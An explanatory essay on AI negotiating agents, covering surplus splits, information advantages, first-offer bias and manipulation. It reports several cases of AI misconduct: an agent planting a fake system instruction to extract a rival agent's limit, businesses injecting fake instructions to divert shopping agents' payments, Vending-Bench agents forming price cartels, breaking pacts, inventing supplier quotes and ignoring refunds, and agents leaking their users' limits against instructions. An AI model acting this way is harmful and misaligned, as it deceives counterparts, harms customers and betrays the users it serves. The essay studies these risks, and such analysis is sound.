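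Training a small model on good examples can raise both its share of the surplus and the total. Bergemann and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on a good home computer, on negotiations that a larger open model, DeepSeek-R1, had conducted with itself. When Qwen3-8B was a buyer facing GPT-4.1, the training raised its share of the surplus in completed deals from 22.4% to 40.8%, and the proportion of possible deals it closed from 53.5% to 69.8%. Multiplying the two figures shows that its expected share of the available surplus rose from 12% to 28%. GPT-4.1 averaged 32% as a buyer in the main tournament, though against tougher opponents on the whole.

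The same training did not help the larger Qwen3-14B as a seller. It learned to hold out for better prices, but the proportion of possible deals it closed with GPT-4.1 fell from 97.3% to 49.3%. Before training, its expected share of the surplus, counting failed deals as zero, was about 38%. After training, that share would have been only 34% even if the model had taken 68% of the surplus in every deal it closed, which was the highest average either trained model reached as a seller in any price range.

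A second round of training, which rewarded the models for results against GPT-4.1, restored the number of deals but erased most of the gains in share. This was partly because a model scored the same zero for its share of the surplus whether it sensibly walked away or accepted a loss, so it learned to close deals at almost any price. Cheap models can become much better negotiators, but someone has to choose the right training goal and test the results in both roles.

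### Whether the gap will shrink

The gap in total surplus should shrink as models improve, because negotiators can't capture more than 100% of what is available. GPT-5 is already close to the maximum in the job-offer case, as are flagship models in supply contracts, while cheaper models have plenty of room to catch up. The worst errors are also disappearing among mid-range models, whose rate of loss-making contracts fell from 19.2% to 0.6%.

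The gap in shares has no such ceiling. However good both agents become, one can still be better than the other, which gives it an advantage in dividing a fixed sum. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) argues from its negotiation experiments that improving models' general capabilities isn't enough to guarantee rational and fair outcomes.

A stronger model doesn't always get a much better price. Against the same GPT-5.2 seller, Liang and Xu found that a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the surplus and a buyer using the cheaper GPT-5-mini got 35.2%. On a surplus of 40, the stronger model was worth about 1.1 to the buyer, so many people would reasonably decide not to pay for it.

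Newer cheap models can still be much easier to fool than expensive ones. *ИИ-агенты покупают поддельные скидки в 37% случаев* (2026) reports a November 2026 test in which Slobodan Manic of the publication No Hacks had nine models choose Christmas presents from invented online shops. Some listings included a suspicious bargain with a perfect rating and a price a quarter or a fifth of normal. Claude Opus 5.5 never chose it in 360 attempts, while Claude Haiku 5.5 chose it in 216 of 360, or 60%. Asking for the best value for money raised the average rate at which the models chose the fake from 19% to 53%.

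That test involved shopping without haggling, and the models ran without the extra checks that a consumer app might include. But it suggests that, a year after Project Deal, a company's best models are still better than its cheapest ones at spotting a trap.

Open-weight models matter here because no company can reserve them for its best customers. They generally trail the best closed models by some months, but that lag is a poor guide to how well they bargain. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, the open DeepSeek-V3 ranked third of five as a buyer, ahead of GPT-4.1, and last as a seller. In Zhu and colleagues' sales, the open DeepSeek-R1 earned 12 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5, and GPT-4.1 earned 13.3 times as much. All five models in the tournament came out in the first half of 2025, yet the best buyer got almost twice the share of the worst. Which recent model people use, and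 how well it is prepared for bargaining, can therefore matter more than whether it is a few months behind.

None of these experiments compares open models from late 2026 with the best closed models from the same period. If the results from 2025 carry over, a charity or consumer group could give people a fairly strong negotiator by training an open model on good examples and adding a check that it stays within their limits. Without that help, most people will probably use whatever comes free with their phone, and Project Deal suggests that they won't notice if it gets them worse deals.

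## What better data and moving first are worth

A company and its customer can use the same model and still be unevenly matched. The company may know much more about the customer than the customer knows about it, or the company may have started using AI negotiators years earlier.

### Why the other side's limit is worth so much

Take the seller who will accept no less than 40, and suppose the seller can make one final offer. The seller doesn't know this buyer's limit, only that buyers' limits are spread evenly between 40 and 100. A price *p* then sells with probability (100 − *p*)/60, so the seller's expected gain is

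(*p* − 40) × (100 − *p*)/60.

This is highest at a price of 70, where it equals 15. A buyer with a limit of 80 pays 70 and keeps 10.

If the seller learns that the buyer's limit is 80, it can charge 79. The buyer still gains 1 by accepting, and the seller gains 39. Across all buyers, knowing each one's limit raises the seller's average gain from 15 to almost the whole surplus of 30. Half of the increase comes from buyers who would have refused to pay 70, and the other half from buyers who would have paid 70 and now pay more.

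A good estimate of the buyer's limit is worth nearly as much to the seller as the exact figure. Suppose the seller estimates the limit at 80 and knows only that it is between 75 and 85. Its best price is 75, which the buyer will always accept. The buyer then keeps 5 on average, which equals the largest possible error in the estimate.

All this assumes that the buyer can't reply with an offer of 45. If both sides can keep making offers, a seller who knows the buyer's limit is 80 still can't make the buyer pay that much.

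### Informed agents that did worse

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) directly tested the value of knowing the other side's limit. Two copies of a model haggled over cheap goods such as rice and soap for up to six rounds. In each round, both sent a message and a price at the same time, and they had a deal once the buyer's price reached the seller's. An agent knew either the other side's exact limit or only the range it came from. The table shows each side's average share of the surplus, counting failed talks as zero.

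| Model | Seller's share, neither knows | Seller's share, only seller knows | Buyer's share, neither knows | Buyer's share, only buyer knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47% | 29% | 53% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 28% | 52% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51% | 33% | 49% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56% | 41% | 44% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60% | 42% | 40% | 35% |

Learning the other side's limit made the agent worse off in all ten comparisons. With a surplus of 40, a seller using Opus 4.7 would gain about 18 if it didn't know the buyer's limit and 11 if it did. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the informed agent gives way to an ambitious opening price from the uninformed one, which can ask for too much without realising it.

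Knowing the other side's priorities didn't reliably help either. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate ten terms of a car purchase, including price, delivery date and warranty. Some agents received a ranked list of what the other side cared about and were advised to use it for their own benefit and concede just enough to get a deal. The main tests used Qwen3-235B, with 100 negotiations for each combination of who had the list.

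The agents understood the lists. In their written reasoning, they named the other side's priorities early, and by the middle of the talks the informed agents' beliefs were more than 70% accurate. But when only the seller had the list, its average score fell from 0.446 to 0.402, on a scale where 0 is the walk-away point and 1 is the ideal deal. The buyer's score rose from 0.650 to 0.719. When only the buyer had the list, its score rose by just 0.016, which could easily be chance.

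The sellers mostly used what they knew to please the buyer. When the two sides wanted different car models, interiors or service packages, the buyer got its way in 63–91% of cases, and sellers who gave in didn't get a noticeably higher price in return. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. Making agents write down what they would give and what they wanted back before each offer didn't fix this, and among informed agents it raised the share of failed talks from 13% to 20%.

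Informed sellers also didn't benefit when Cosentino and colleagues repeated the test with DeepSeek-R1. The lists of priorities did help the two sides find better trades, since their combined score was highest when both had one. But a list of priorities isn't a reservation price, so this experiment is weaker evidence about a seller who knows that the buyer will pay 80.

Some models also fail to use their own advantages. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models haggle over a house that the seller would sell for $225,000 and the buyer would buy for $235,000. People given the same task usually settled at $230,000. When one side had better alternatives and more time, GPT-4o-mini still settled at $225,000 and GPT-4.1-nano at $235,000, whichever side had these advantages. As a buyer, o4-mini made its sharpest concessions when it was in the stronger position.

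### When knowing the limit pays

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that better-informed suppliers took more of the surplus. In one version, the supplier had costs of 40 and the purchaser could pay up to 120. In another, the figures were 70 and 150. The supplier always spoke first. When it knew the purchaser's ceiling, it opened higher, conceded less and took up to 56% of the surplus in the first version and 68% in the second. Even at 68%, the price would be about 124, which leaves the purchaser about 26 below its ceiling.

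Partial knowledge could be worse than none. In the second version, suppliers who knew that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no other supplier, but didn't know its ceiling, almost never reached a deal, probably because they knew they could push but not how far. This is weak evidence, since each condition had only three runs and the paper's run-by-run record of agreements can't be matched to the information levels.

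*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on when knowledge helps a negotiator. It tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. A buyer and a seller knew either each other's exact limits or only that a deal was possible. In the shortest talks, one agent named a price and the other could only accept or reject it, as in the calculation above.

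Here the models' results were close to the theory. When the agents knew the exact limits, GPT-5.1 sellers took 97.3% of the surplus if they made the offer and 0.4% if they responded to one. When the agents knew only that a deal was possible, the sellers took 68.8% and 27.4%, respectively.

Longer negotiations made most models fairer. With two messages, GPT-6 Sol's average fairness score matched that of a 98–2 split. With six, it matched that of a 71–29 split. Opus 5.5's scores matched splits of about 94–6 and 64–36. The rules don't explain the change, because the agent that opens a six-message negotiation also makes the last offer. A ruthless agent would wait for that offer and then demand nearly everything. GPT-5.1 sometimes did this, and Grok 4.7 sellers who went first still took 98.7% with six messages.

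Knowing the limit therefore seems to help when an agent can make a final offer and uses that power. In the *Used Car Salesbots?* experiment, both sides named prices at once, so neither could make the other a final offer. Erdogan and colleagues also gave exact limits to only one side, and an informed agent that moved second could still get less than its uninformed opponent.

Knowing too much can also lead both sides to miss a deal. In a market with three buyers and three sellers who each named one price, showing everyone's exact limits led sellers to ask for more and, with most models, buyers to offer less. With Opus 5.5, the traders' total gains fell from 94.6% to 64.1% of the maximum.

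### Whether the weakness will last

Models' failure to exploit what they know probably won't protect anyone for long. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to earn as much as possible as a buyer that knew the seller's limit. Its share of the surplus rose by 34 or 37 percentage points, depending on the training method. When neither side knew the other's limit, the same training raised its share by only 14 or 10 points. The model practised only in the informed condition, which may explain part of the difference. Still, it clearly learned to use the information, and it also became less honest.

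Training can also teach an agent to bargain well without inside information. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a trained buyer with 30 billion parameters took 41% of the surplus from a GPT-5.4 seller it had not trained against. The best buyer without this training, GPT-5.4, took 18%. The trained seller in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) learned to probe several buyers with private budgets and close deals with those who could pay most, and it earned more than leading general models. A seller with this skill needs less data in advance because it can learn what buyers can pay during the talks.

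The newest general models already show some of this behaviour. Erdogan and colleagues had agents swap goods, giving them either rankings of each side's preferences or exact values. With exact values, GPT-6 Sol made more counteroffers that raised its own gain but lowered the total. In markets where the second agent had more room to do this, its gain rose by 11 points and the other agent's fell by 22.5, both as percentages of the maximum total. Rankings were enough to find good trades, and exact values mostly helped agents compete over how to split the gains. With ten kinds of goods, though, exact values raised the total for nine of the ten models, because good trades were harder to find.

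### Who has the data

These experiments gave agents exact limits, but a company usually has to estimate a customer's limit from things like past purchases, late payments and how quickly the customer accepted the last price rise. The experiments don't show how accurate a real company's estimates can be. A company that can estimate the limit to within 5 can take most of the surplus, but knowing only that it lies between 40 and 100 gives the company little advantage.

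The best source of data on how much a customer would pay is often the customer's own AI. An agent needs to know, for example, that its user hopes to pay $500 but would pay $1,000, and the seller wants to learn the second figure. Erdogan and colleagues cite a Lloyds Banking Group survey in which 56% of UK adults had used AI to help manage their money in the past year. The companies that run these assistants may therefore know more about many people's limits than any shop does.

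An agent can also reveal its user's lowest price. In the house sale, seller agents using three of the four models often did this early, even though their instructions forbade it. Using an AI negotiator therefore put these sellers at an information disadvantage, which it should have prevented.

An AI negotiator that everyone has can offset the other side's better data in several ways. The simplest is to block any message that contains the user's limit, though the pattern of the agent's offers can still reveal it. Users can also pool what they know. Vertice's collection of software contracts shows that buyers can have data too, and a consumer group could collect the prices its members paid for broadband.

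Searching for alternatives may work best, because it makes the seller's data out of date. If the buyer's agent finds the same item elsewhere for 65, the buyer's limit falls from 80 to 65, and a seller who insists on 79 loses the sale. This protects only people who have alternatives and whose agents compare offers.

A mediator can make better use of exact data than agents bargaining directly can. Erdogan and colleagues had a third copy of the model act as mediator and propose swaps to maximise the total gain, and each side could privately accept or reject them. Across the four models tested, the mediator came close to the maximum when it knew everyone's exact values, while agents that bargained directly did better with only rankings. But the mediator aimed for the largest total rather than a fair split, and the parties in a real dispute would have to trust it with their limits.

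### Being first with an offer

Moving first can mean making the first offer in a negotiation or being among the first to use AI negotiators. The evidence on first offers is much better, although in the supply-contract experiment, who made the first offer mattered little compared with instructions about patience.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied the choice between competing offers. They built a simulated market in which customers' agents searched for businesses, questioned the businesses' agents, received proposals and paid. Customers wanted particular dishes from a Mexican restaurant or particular jobs from a contractor, along with features such as outdoor seating. A purchase counted as a success only if it met every requirement. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

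When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. They did worse with ordinary keyword search, and longer lists of results made outcomes even worse. In the larger restaurant market, going from 3 results to 100 cut customers' total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see.

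The agents also strongly tended to take the first proposal they received, choosing the first of three 60–100% of the time and the third almost never. In some tests, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 always took the first. The least skewed result came from GPT-4.1 choosing contractors, where it took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first usually gives a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A business's place in the search results affected the leading models' choices far less.

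Taking the first offer does no harm if the others are identical, but the buyer loses out if a better one arrives a minute after the agent has paid. If real agents behave this way, a business gains more from answering quickly than from cutting its price, and a buyer can't rely on competition to protect it from a seller who knows the most it will pay.

The researchers also had businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. Some invented awards or satisfied customers, and some warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others added fake system instructions for agents to choose them, or claimed that their competitors were under criminal investigation.

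Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these manipulation attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, although the strongest fake instructions had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B, were much easier to fool, and fake instructions often diverted all their payments to the manipulator. Sonnet 4.5 was the hardest to manipulate but also among the most biased towards the first proposal, so a seller who can't fool a good agent may still beat honest rivals by making an offer first.

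The tests used 2025 models in markets where nobody learned from experience, so the size of the bias may have changed. The advantage of replying first should also be one of the easier ones to remove. An agent could wait ten minutes before choosing, or a marketplace could release all proposals at once. If agents then compared the offers properly, replying in one second would have no advantage over replying in nine minutes.

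### Being first to adopt

How long a head start lasts depends partly on contracts. In the earlier contest example, the weaker side got 10% of the prize instead of 40% when terms were fixed before it had the tool. If a contract creates a surplus of 40 a year and the customer is the weaker side, the customer loses 12 a year for as long as those terms last.

Suppose suppliers get the tool one year before their customers. With one-year contracts, every customer signs one bad contract and loses 12. With five-year contracts, if renewals are spread evenly, only one customer in five signs during that year, and each of them loses 60. The average loss is 12 either way, but longer contracts concentrate it on fewer customers.

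That changes if the leader can choose when people sign. A supplier with a year's head start could offer all its customers a small discount to renew early for five years, and the average loss could approach 60. The most worrying sign during a period of unequal access would therefore be a rush to renew early for longer terms. A right to reopen the contract after a year would remove most of the advantage.

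Accumulated data gives a less durable lead than it might seem. Errors in an estimate typically shrink with the square root of the number of records, so halving them takes four times as many records. If a seller's estimates of buyers' limits can be off by 10, quadrupling its data cuts that to 5 and gains it about 5 per sale. Quadrupling again gains only 2.5. Old records also become less useful because people's limits change when they get a new job or a better offer.

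Latecomers can get data about tactics more easily than data about people. Bergemann and colleagues trained their small model on another model's negotiations, so a latecomer doesn't need years of customer conversations to learn how to negotiate. But simulated negotiations can't show what a particular tenant can afford. An early user's lasting advantage is therefore more likely to come from customer records than from better tactics.

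Binding commitments are the third way to make a lead last. The two-message talks are the closest test, because the rules made the first agent's offer final. GPT-5.1 sellers settled for almost nothing when the buyer went first, which suggests that an agent with ordinary instructions will give in to a demand it treats as final.

A buyer could commit too. If the seller knew that the buyer's agent would refuse any price above 65, the seller's best price would be 65, and the buyer would gain 15 instead of 1. If the seller has already committed to 79, refusing costs the buyer only 1 but costs the seller 39. But a seller has no reason to believe a stranger who claims to have such a rule, and may never deal with that buyer again.

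A large company can make its refusals believable because it deals with so many people. A widely used consumer agent might do the same for its users. If a million people used an agent that always walked away from certain tactics, sellers would meet it every day and learn that those tactics lose sales. This would give small buyers a reputation for firmness that none could build alone. But the agent would have to give up some deals its users would rather have accepted, and the strategy is untested.

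## Whether ruthless users do better than scrupulous ones

In the sale between 40 and 80, inventing a rival buyer raised the seller's expected gain from 24 to 28, not counting the consequences if the buyer sees through the lie. Two contests between AI agents give some idea of how ruthlessness helps or hurts the agents that use it. One consisted of single deals between agents with no shared history, and the other lasted a simulated year.

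### A competition in which only the instructions differed

*Advancing AI Negotiations* describes a competition, run by Michelle Vaccaro and her colleagues, in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI agents. The agents then held over 180,000 negotiations. They all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so differences in their results came mainly from the instructions. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that many entrants expected a ruthless agent to do best.

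In a preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. Entrants saw how their agents had done and could rewrite the agents' instructions. In the final, 197 agents negotiated the price of a chair, a job contract and a rental contract. Each agent met every other agent twice in each exercise, once in each role. Each contract covered several issues, and agents earned points for the terms they got.

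The researchers had GPT-4.5 score each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and pushing one's own interests). An agent could score high on both. The table gives the researchers' estimates of how the result of an agent scoring 100 differed from that of an agent scoring 0. "Unclear" means the difference wasn't statistically significant.

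| Negotiation | Average result | Warmth, all talks | Dominance, all talks | Warmth, completed deals | Dominance, completed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table price | $37 | +$12 | unclear | −$12 | unclear |
| Chair price | $28 | +$6 | +$6 | unclear | +$8 |
| Job contract | 1,634 points | +223 | unclear | −66 | +56 |
| Rental contract | 1,900 points | +452 | unclear | −179 | unclear |

Warm agents usually got slightly worse terms in the deals they made, but they made more deals. Dominant agents got better terms in two of the four negotiations. They also had longer conversations, and long conversations were much more likely to end without a deal.

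In the job negotiation, each side averaged about 2,150 points with a deal and got 500 without one. Agents reached a deal 69% of the time. At that rate, a dominant agent's extra 56 points per deal would disappear if it failed to reach a deal in just over two more of every hundred negotiations.

These estimates don't prove that warmth caused the better results, since people who wrote friendly instructions may also have written instructions that were better in other ways. Warmth and dominance together explained 1% or less of the variation in what agents gained from individual negotiations.

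### Five ways to sell the same chair

In the chair negotiation, the buyer could get a similar chair from a store for $120, and the seller could sell this one back to the store for $40. A deal therefore created a surplus of $80. The researchers published sample negotiations, including these five in which the named agent was the seller:

| Seller's agent | Main tactic | Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
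|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist 2.0 | Builds rapport and uses what it learns | $126, with a small cushion | $86 | −$6 |
| Inject+Voss | Tricks the other AI into revealing its limit | $120 | $80 | $0 |
| NegoMate | Prepares in detail before making offers | $100 | $60 | $20 |
| Mr. Nice Guy | Thanks the other side and offers help | $80 | $40 | $40 |
| The Art of the Deal | Lies, attacks and threatens | No deal | $0 | $0 |

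The gains exclude the value of the cushion. Each row is a single example, so the order is weak evidence of how the agents did on average.

The agent called The Art of the Deal had instructions to lie about deadlines, invent facts and exaggerate competition. In its sample sale, the buyer had already mentioned the store's price of about $120. The agent asked for $150, insisted that the buyer wouldn't find a better deal anywhere, and refused to go below $140. It also told the buyer twice that the store would pay it only $40, which a hard bargainer should never reveal. The buyer left for the store. An agent called Loser, instructed only to be the worst negotiator possible, similarly lost its sample sale by holding out for $200. Other agents routinely walked away from The Art of the Deal, according to MIT Sloan (2026), so it struggled to gain much for itself.

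Inject+Voss was much more effective. It sent the other agent a message that looked like a routine system instruction. The message asked for every offer that agent planned to make, including its last, and falsely promised that the answer would stay private. In the sample, the buyer's agent named $120 as its final offer, and Inject+Voss accepted immediately. In other experiments, agents that knew the other side's limit didn't press for it. Inject+Voss avoided that problem by taking the best offer on the list.

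This agent came second in value claimed, but its counterparts' ratings put it in the bottom 12%. Those ratings lowered its overall rank because the competition scored agents on the impression they made as well as on what they gained. Someone selling one used chair to a stranger isn't scored on the impression they make. The ratings also came from AI agents, although in a separate test similar AI ratings correlated moderately well (0.58) with human negotiators' ratings.

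Therapist 2.0 is more troubling because it left the other side satisfied. It was instructed to make the other side feel understood, ask about their lives and wishes, and use everything it learned to get as much as possible from the deal. It was also instructed to open with an extreme offer and never reveal its own limit. It scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. In the sample, it praised the buyer's vision for the living room and sold the chair for $6 more than the store's price. Across the competition, it did well at reaching deals, increasing both its own gain and the joint gain, and leaving a good impression.

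The warmth score therefore measures friendliness and is a poor guide to honesty. Even Mr. Nice Guy, which also scored 95, had instructions to act as though it weren't thinking of its own gain and, as a buyer, to try offering $0. The competition shows that open hostility loses an agent deals, but not that honest agents beat friendly manipulators.

The overall winner, NegoMate, is better news for scrupulous users because anyone can copy its approach without deceiving the other side. Its instructions made it work through its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before each negotiation, and keep this analysis hidden. It came first in points earned, second in counterparts' ratings and third in total value created.

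### Price pacts between vending machines

Agents in Vending-Bench Arena, a test from the AI safety company Andon Labs, can punish each other later for bad behaviour, which the competition's agents couldn't do. The Arena extends a test in which a single agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, that test includes suppliers that act against the agent's interests. In the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location, can email, trade with and pay each other, and are scored only on their final bank balance.

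The round on July 24, 2026 had three agents, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. TechFeed reports that each agent had information that the others were AIs, but that human pseudonyms hid which model each one ran on.

All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15 and promised they would all sell out at a profit within days. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), the other two agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

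A machine that breaks the pact can make more money for a day but lose more than it gained once the others respond. Suppose 300 customers a day each buy a bottle from the cheapest of three machines, or spread out evenly if prices are equal. If every machine keeps the pact, each sells 100 bottles at a profit of $0.65, which makes $65 a day. A machine that charges a cent less sells all 300 and makes $192, a gain of $127. If the others respond the next day with a price war that cuts everyone's profit to $0.10 a bottle, each machine makes $10 a day, which is $55 less than under the pact. By the third day of the war, the machine that broke the pact has lost more than the $127 it gained.

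Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. (Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished highest with $11,182, but TechFeed gives that figure as Opus 5's average in the version without competitors.) TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 also behaved badly, inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds.

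So the two agents that made the most money both broke agreements. But this was one round with three models, and Kimi K3 may simply have been worse at running a business. Earlier tests show no steady link between misconduct and profit:

- GPT-5.5 made more money in the Arena than Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 invented quotes when it negotiated with suppliers and paid none of the hundreds of refunds that customers asked for. GPT-5.5 quoted real prices and refunded everyone, though it did take part in price cartels.
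- Claude Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than earlier Claude models and showed none of their deception, but it performed worse, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026).
- Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper competing distributor and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock, as Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes. In other simulations it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 for Opus 4.8. The news aggregator Distill Intelligence nevertheless reports that it underperformed.

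Opus 4.8's result is weak evidence that honesty costs money, because the model also handled adversarial agents poorly. An agent that doesn't lie can still check other agents' claims, and GPT-5.5's result suggests that an agent can deal honestly with suppliers and customers and still make high profits.

Keeping agreements isn't always good for the public. Sol saved its customers a cent a bottle by breaking the price pact. According to Futurism, bottled water rose to $3 when an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, got its rivals to coordinate prices. A user who wants a scrupulous agent therefore has to decide whether it should consider only the parties to a deal or also the people the deal harms.

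### When a lie pays

The invented rival buyer makes it possible to work out how much detection matters. Suppose the buyer sees through the lie with probability *s* and walks away. The liar's expected gain is then

28 × (1 − *s*),

which is more than the honest seller's 24 only if *s* is below 1/7, or about 14%.

A buyer who badly needs the item may see through the lie but keep bargaining. The chance that this buyer accepts the liar's price of 75 falls back to 60%, so the seller can still expect 21. The lie now pays unless the buyer spots it more than 57% of the time. The ability to leave therefore protects the buyer even if their AI is no better at spotting lies, because a seller who is caught loses more when the buyer can leave.

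If the buyer discovers the lie only after the sale and refuses to deal with the seller again, the seller also loses future deals, each of which would have been worth 24 to an honest seller.

| What happens if the buyer discovers the lie | The lie pays if the chance of discovery is below |
|---|---|
| The buyer keeps bargaining but ignores the claim | 57% |
| The buyer walks away from this deal | 14% |
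| The buyer cancels one later deal | 17% |
| The buyer cancels five later deals | 3% |

A supplier who expects to renew a contract every year has a strong reason not to lie about facts likely to come out, but a landlord whose tenant is moving away has much less reason to be honest.

Among strangers, the threat of losing later deals deters lying only if other people hear about the lie. Suppose a seller lies to a long series of one-time buyers, each of whom has a 5% chance of finding out. If the buyers who find out tell no one, the seller gains an extra 4 per sale indefinitely. If their agents share a record of proven lies, the seller can expect to be exposed after about 20 sales, having gained an extra 80. Losing four later sales, worth 96 in total, would exceed that gain.

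The record is useless if the seller can open a new account under another name for less than those lost sales are worth. A permanent pseudonym is enough to prevent this, because other people only need to know that they are dealing with the same party as before. In the Arena, agents could in principle punish whoever had broken a pact under a given pseudonym. But because the pseudonyms hid which model each agent was, an agent couldn't use any information about how Sol had behaved elsewhere.

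Reputation may also attach to the model rather than its user. If Sol became known for breaking price pacts, other agents might refuse to make agreements with any Sol agent, even one whose owner had told it to keep every promise. Scrupulous users would then bear some of the consequences of ruthless users' behaviour.

None of this deters a lie that nobody can detect. The Art of the Deal told a buyer who had just described a better deal that none existed. An invented quote from another distributor is much harder to detect, since distributors don't normally publish what they offer each customer. Inject+Voss's trick was visible in the transcript, but a person who delegates a chair purchase to save time probably won't read it. In Project Deal, people with weaker agents didn't notice that they were getting worse prices. Therapist 2.0's approach may not involve any false statements.

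An AI that has been tricked may still be satisfied. Agents in the competition rated each other whether or not they reached a deal, and nearly all the ratings after a deal were high. The low average rating for Inject+Voss therefore probably came mostly from talks that ended without a deal, rather than from agents that revealed their limits and then accepted a bad price.

### Whether ruthlessness spreads

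People may copy ruthless tactics even when those tactics don't work. In the preliminary round of the negotiation competition, warmth helped agents gain more and dominance had no clear effect. Yet after getting their results, the 157 entrants who competed in both rounds made their agents less warm and more dominant, on average. The researchers suggest that competitive pressure may have caused the change.

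The tougher instructions may have led to fewer deals. Agents agreed on a price for the table 75% of the time in the preliminary round, but on a price for the chair only 68% of the time in the final. The researchers think the final had fewer deals because its negotiations were more complex. That makes sense for the contracts, but the chair negotiation was only about price, like the table negotiation. The two exercises may have differed in other ways, so the drop is only weak evidence that tougher instructions prevented deals.

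The researchers also estimated how an agent's result depended on the other side's style. In the chair negotiation, raising an agent's dominance from 0 to 100 went with a gain of about $6 for that agent and a loss of about $5 for its counterpart. If both sides became more dominant, the effects would roughly cancel out, much as Dafoe and colleagues expect when everyone gets better at coercion. Raising an agent's warmth went with a gain of about $6 for that agent and $9 for its counterpart, so if both became warmer, each would gain about $15. These figures extend an average trend to the ends of the scale, but they suggest that an agent's warmth benefits its counterpart more than the agent itself.

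Using an agent may make people more willing to deceive. The Psychologist describes a study in which people who imagined programming an agent to negotiate for them endorsed deceptive tactics more than people who imagined negotiating themselves. The tactics included having the agent show anger to win concessions. In a second study, people with worse experiences in past negotiations were more willing to deceive, whether or not they used an agent. If people's actual behavior follows the same pattern, a manipulator's victims may be more likely to choose a ruthless agent next time.

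These were answers to questionnaires, so they show what people consider acceptable rather than what they would do with money at stake. Developers can also make agents more ruthless without anyone asking. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model only to earn more, it became less honest.

Whether ruthless agents take over depends on how they do against each other as well as against scrupulous ones. Suppose agents meet at random to divide a surplus of 40, with these invented average gains for the agent in each row:

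| | Against a scrupulous agent | Against a ruthless agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Scrupulous agent** | 20 | 10 |
| **Ruthless agent** | 30 | 6 |

Two ruthless agents gain only 6 each because most of their talks fail. If nearly everyone is scrupulous, a ruthless agent gains 30 instead of 20, so people have a reason to switch to ruthless agents. As ruthless agents become more common, they meet each other more often and lose their advantage. The two types do equally well once about 71% of agents are ruthless. In this example, equal access removes the manipulators' advantage, but everyone gains about 12.9 per negotiation, down from 20 when all agents were scrupulous.

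Now suppose scrupulous agents recognise ruthless ones and walk away half the time. A ruthless agent's average gain against a scrupulous one falls from 30 to 15. In a mostly scrupulous population, it does worse than the scrupulous agents, which still gain 20 from each other, so ruthlessness doesn't spread. Walking away slightly more than a third of the time would be enough, because it brings the ruthless agent's average below 20.

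The same policy works badly if it starts when too many agents are already ruthless. Scrupulous agents that walk away half the time gain only 5 on average against a ruthless agent, while two ruthless agents gain 6 each. Once more than about 83% of agents are ruthless, the remaining scrupulous users would do better by switching to ruthless agents.

In this example, a scrupulous user also gives up 10 each time their agent walks away from a ruthless one, and the benefit goes mostly to other people, who will meet fewer ruthless agents in future. Someone making a single purchase would rather take the 10 and let others do the refusing. If enough people think this way, the refusals stop and ruthlessness becomes an advantage again.

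## Whether a person's own AI can protect them from manipulation

Walking away from a manipulator works only if someone notices the manipulation. The view that AI negotiators cancel the manipulator's advantage assumes that a person's AI will notice manipulation and that defences will improve as fast as attacks. But a manipulator can choose to target the AI, the person it represents, or people with no AI help.

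### Why protecting one target can leave another exposed

Suppose a tenant's AI delegate ignores any claim about rival applicants that comes without proof. The landlord's AI can't fool the delegate with invented rivals, but it can message the tenant directly and warn that they are about to lose the flat because their delegate won't compromise. If the tenant panics and overrules the delegate, the delegate has failed to protect them.

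If a person negotiates only through their own AI, the other side can't persuade them directly, but the AI may still reveal what they are willing to pay. In *When Agents Shop for You* (2026), buyers' agents received a description of a consumer that contained no dollar amounts. A seller's AI that read only the transcripts of their shopping could still infer what each consumer would pay, almost one for one, from patterns in the agents' behaviour. The paper suggests using an intermediary that strips out the personal description, or pooling many buyers so that no seller can link a transcript to a person.

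None of this helps a neighbour who has no AI, and whom the manipulator can approach instead.

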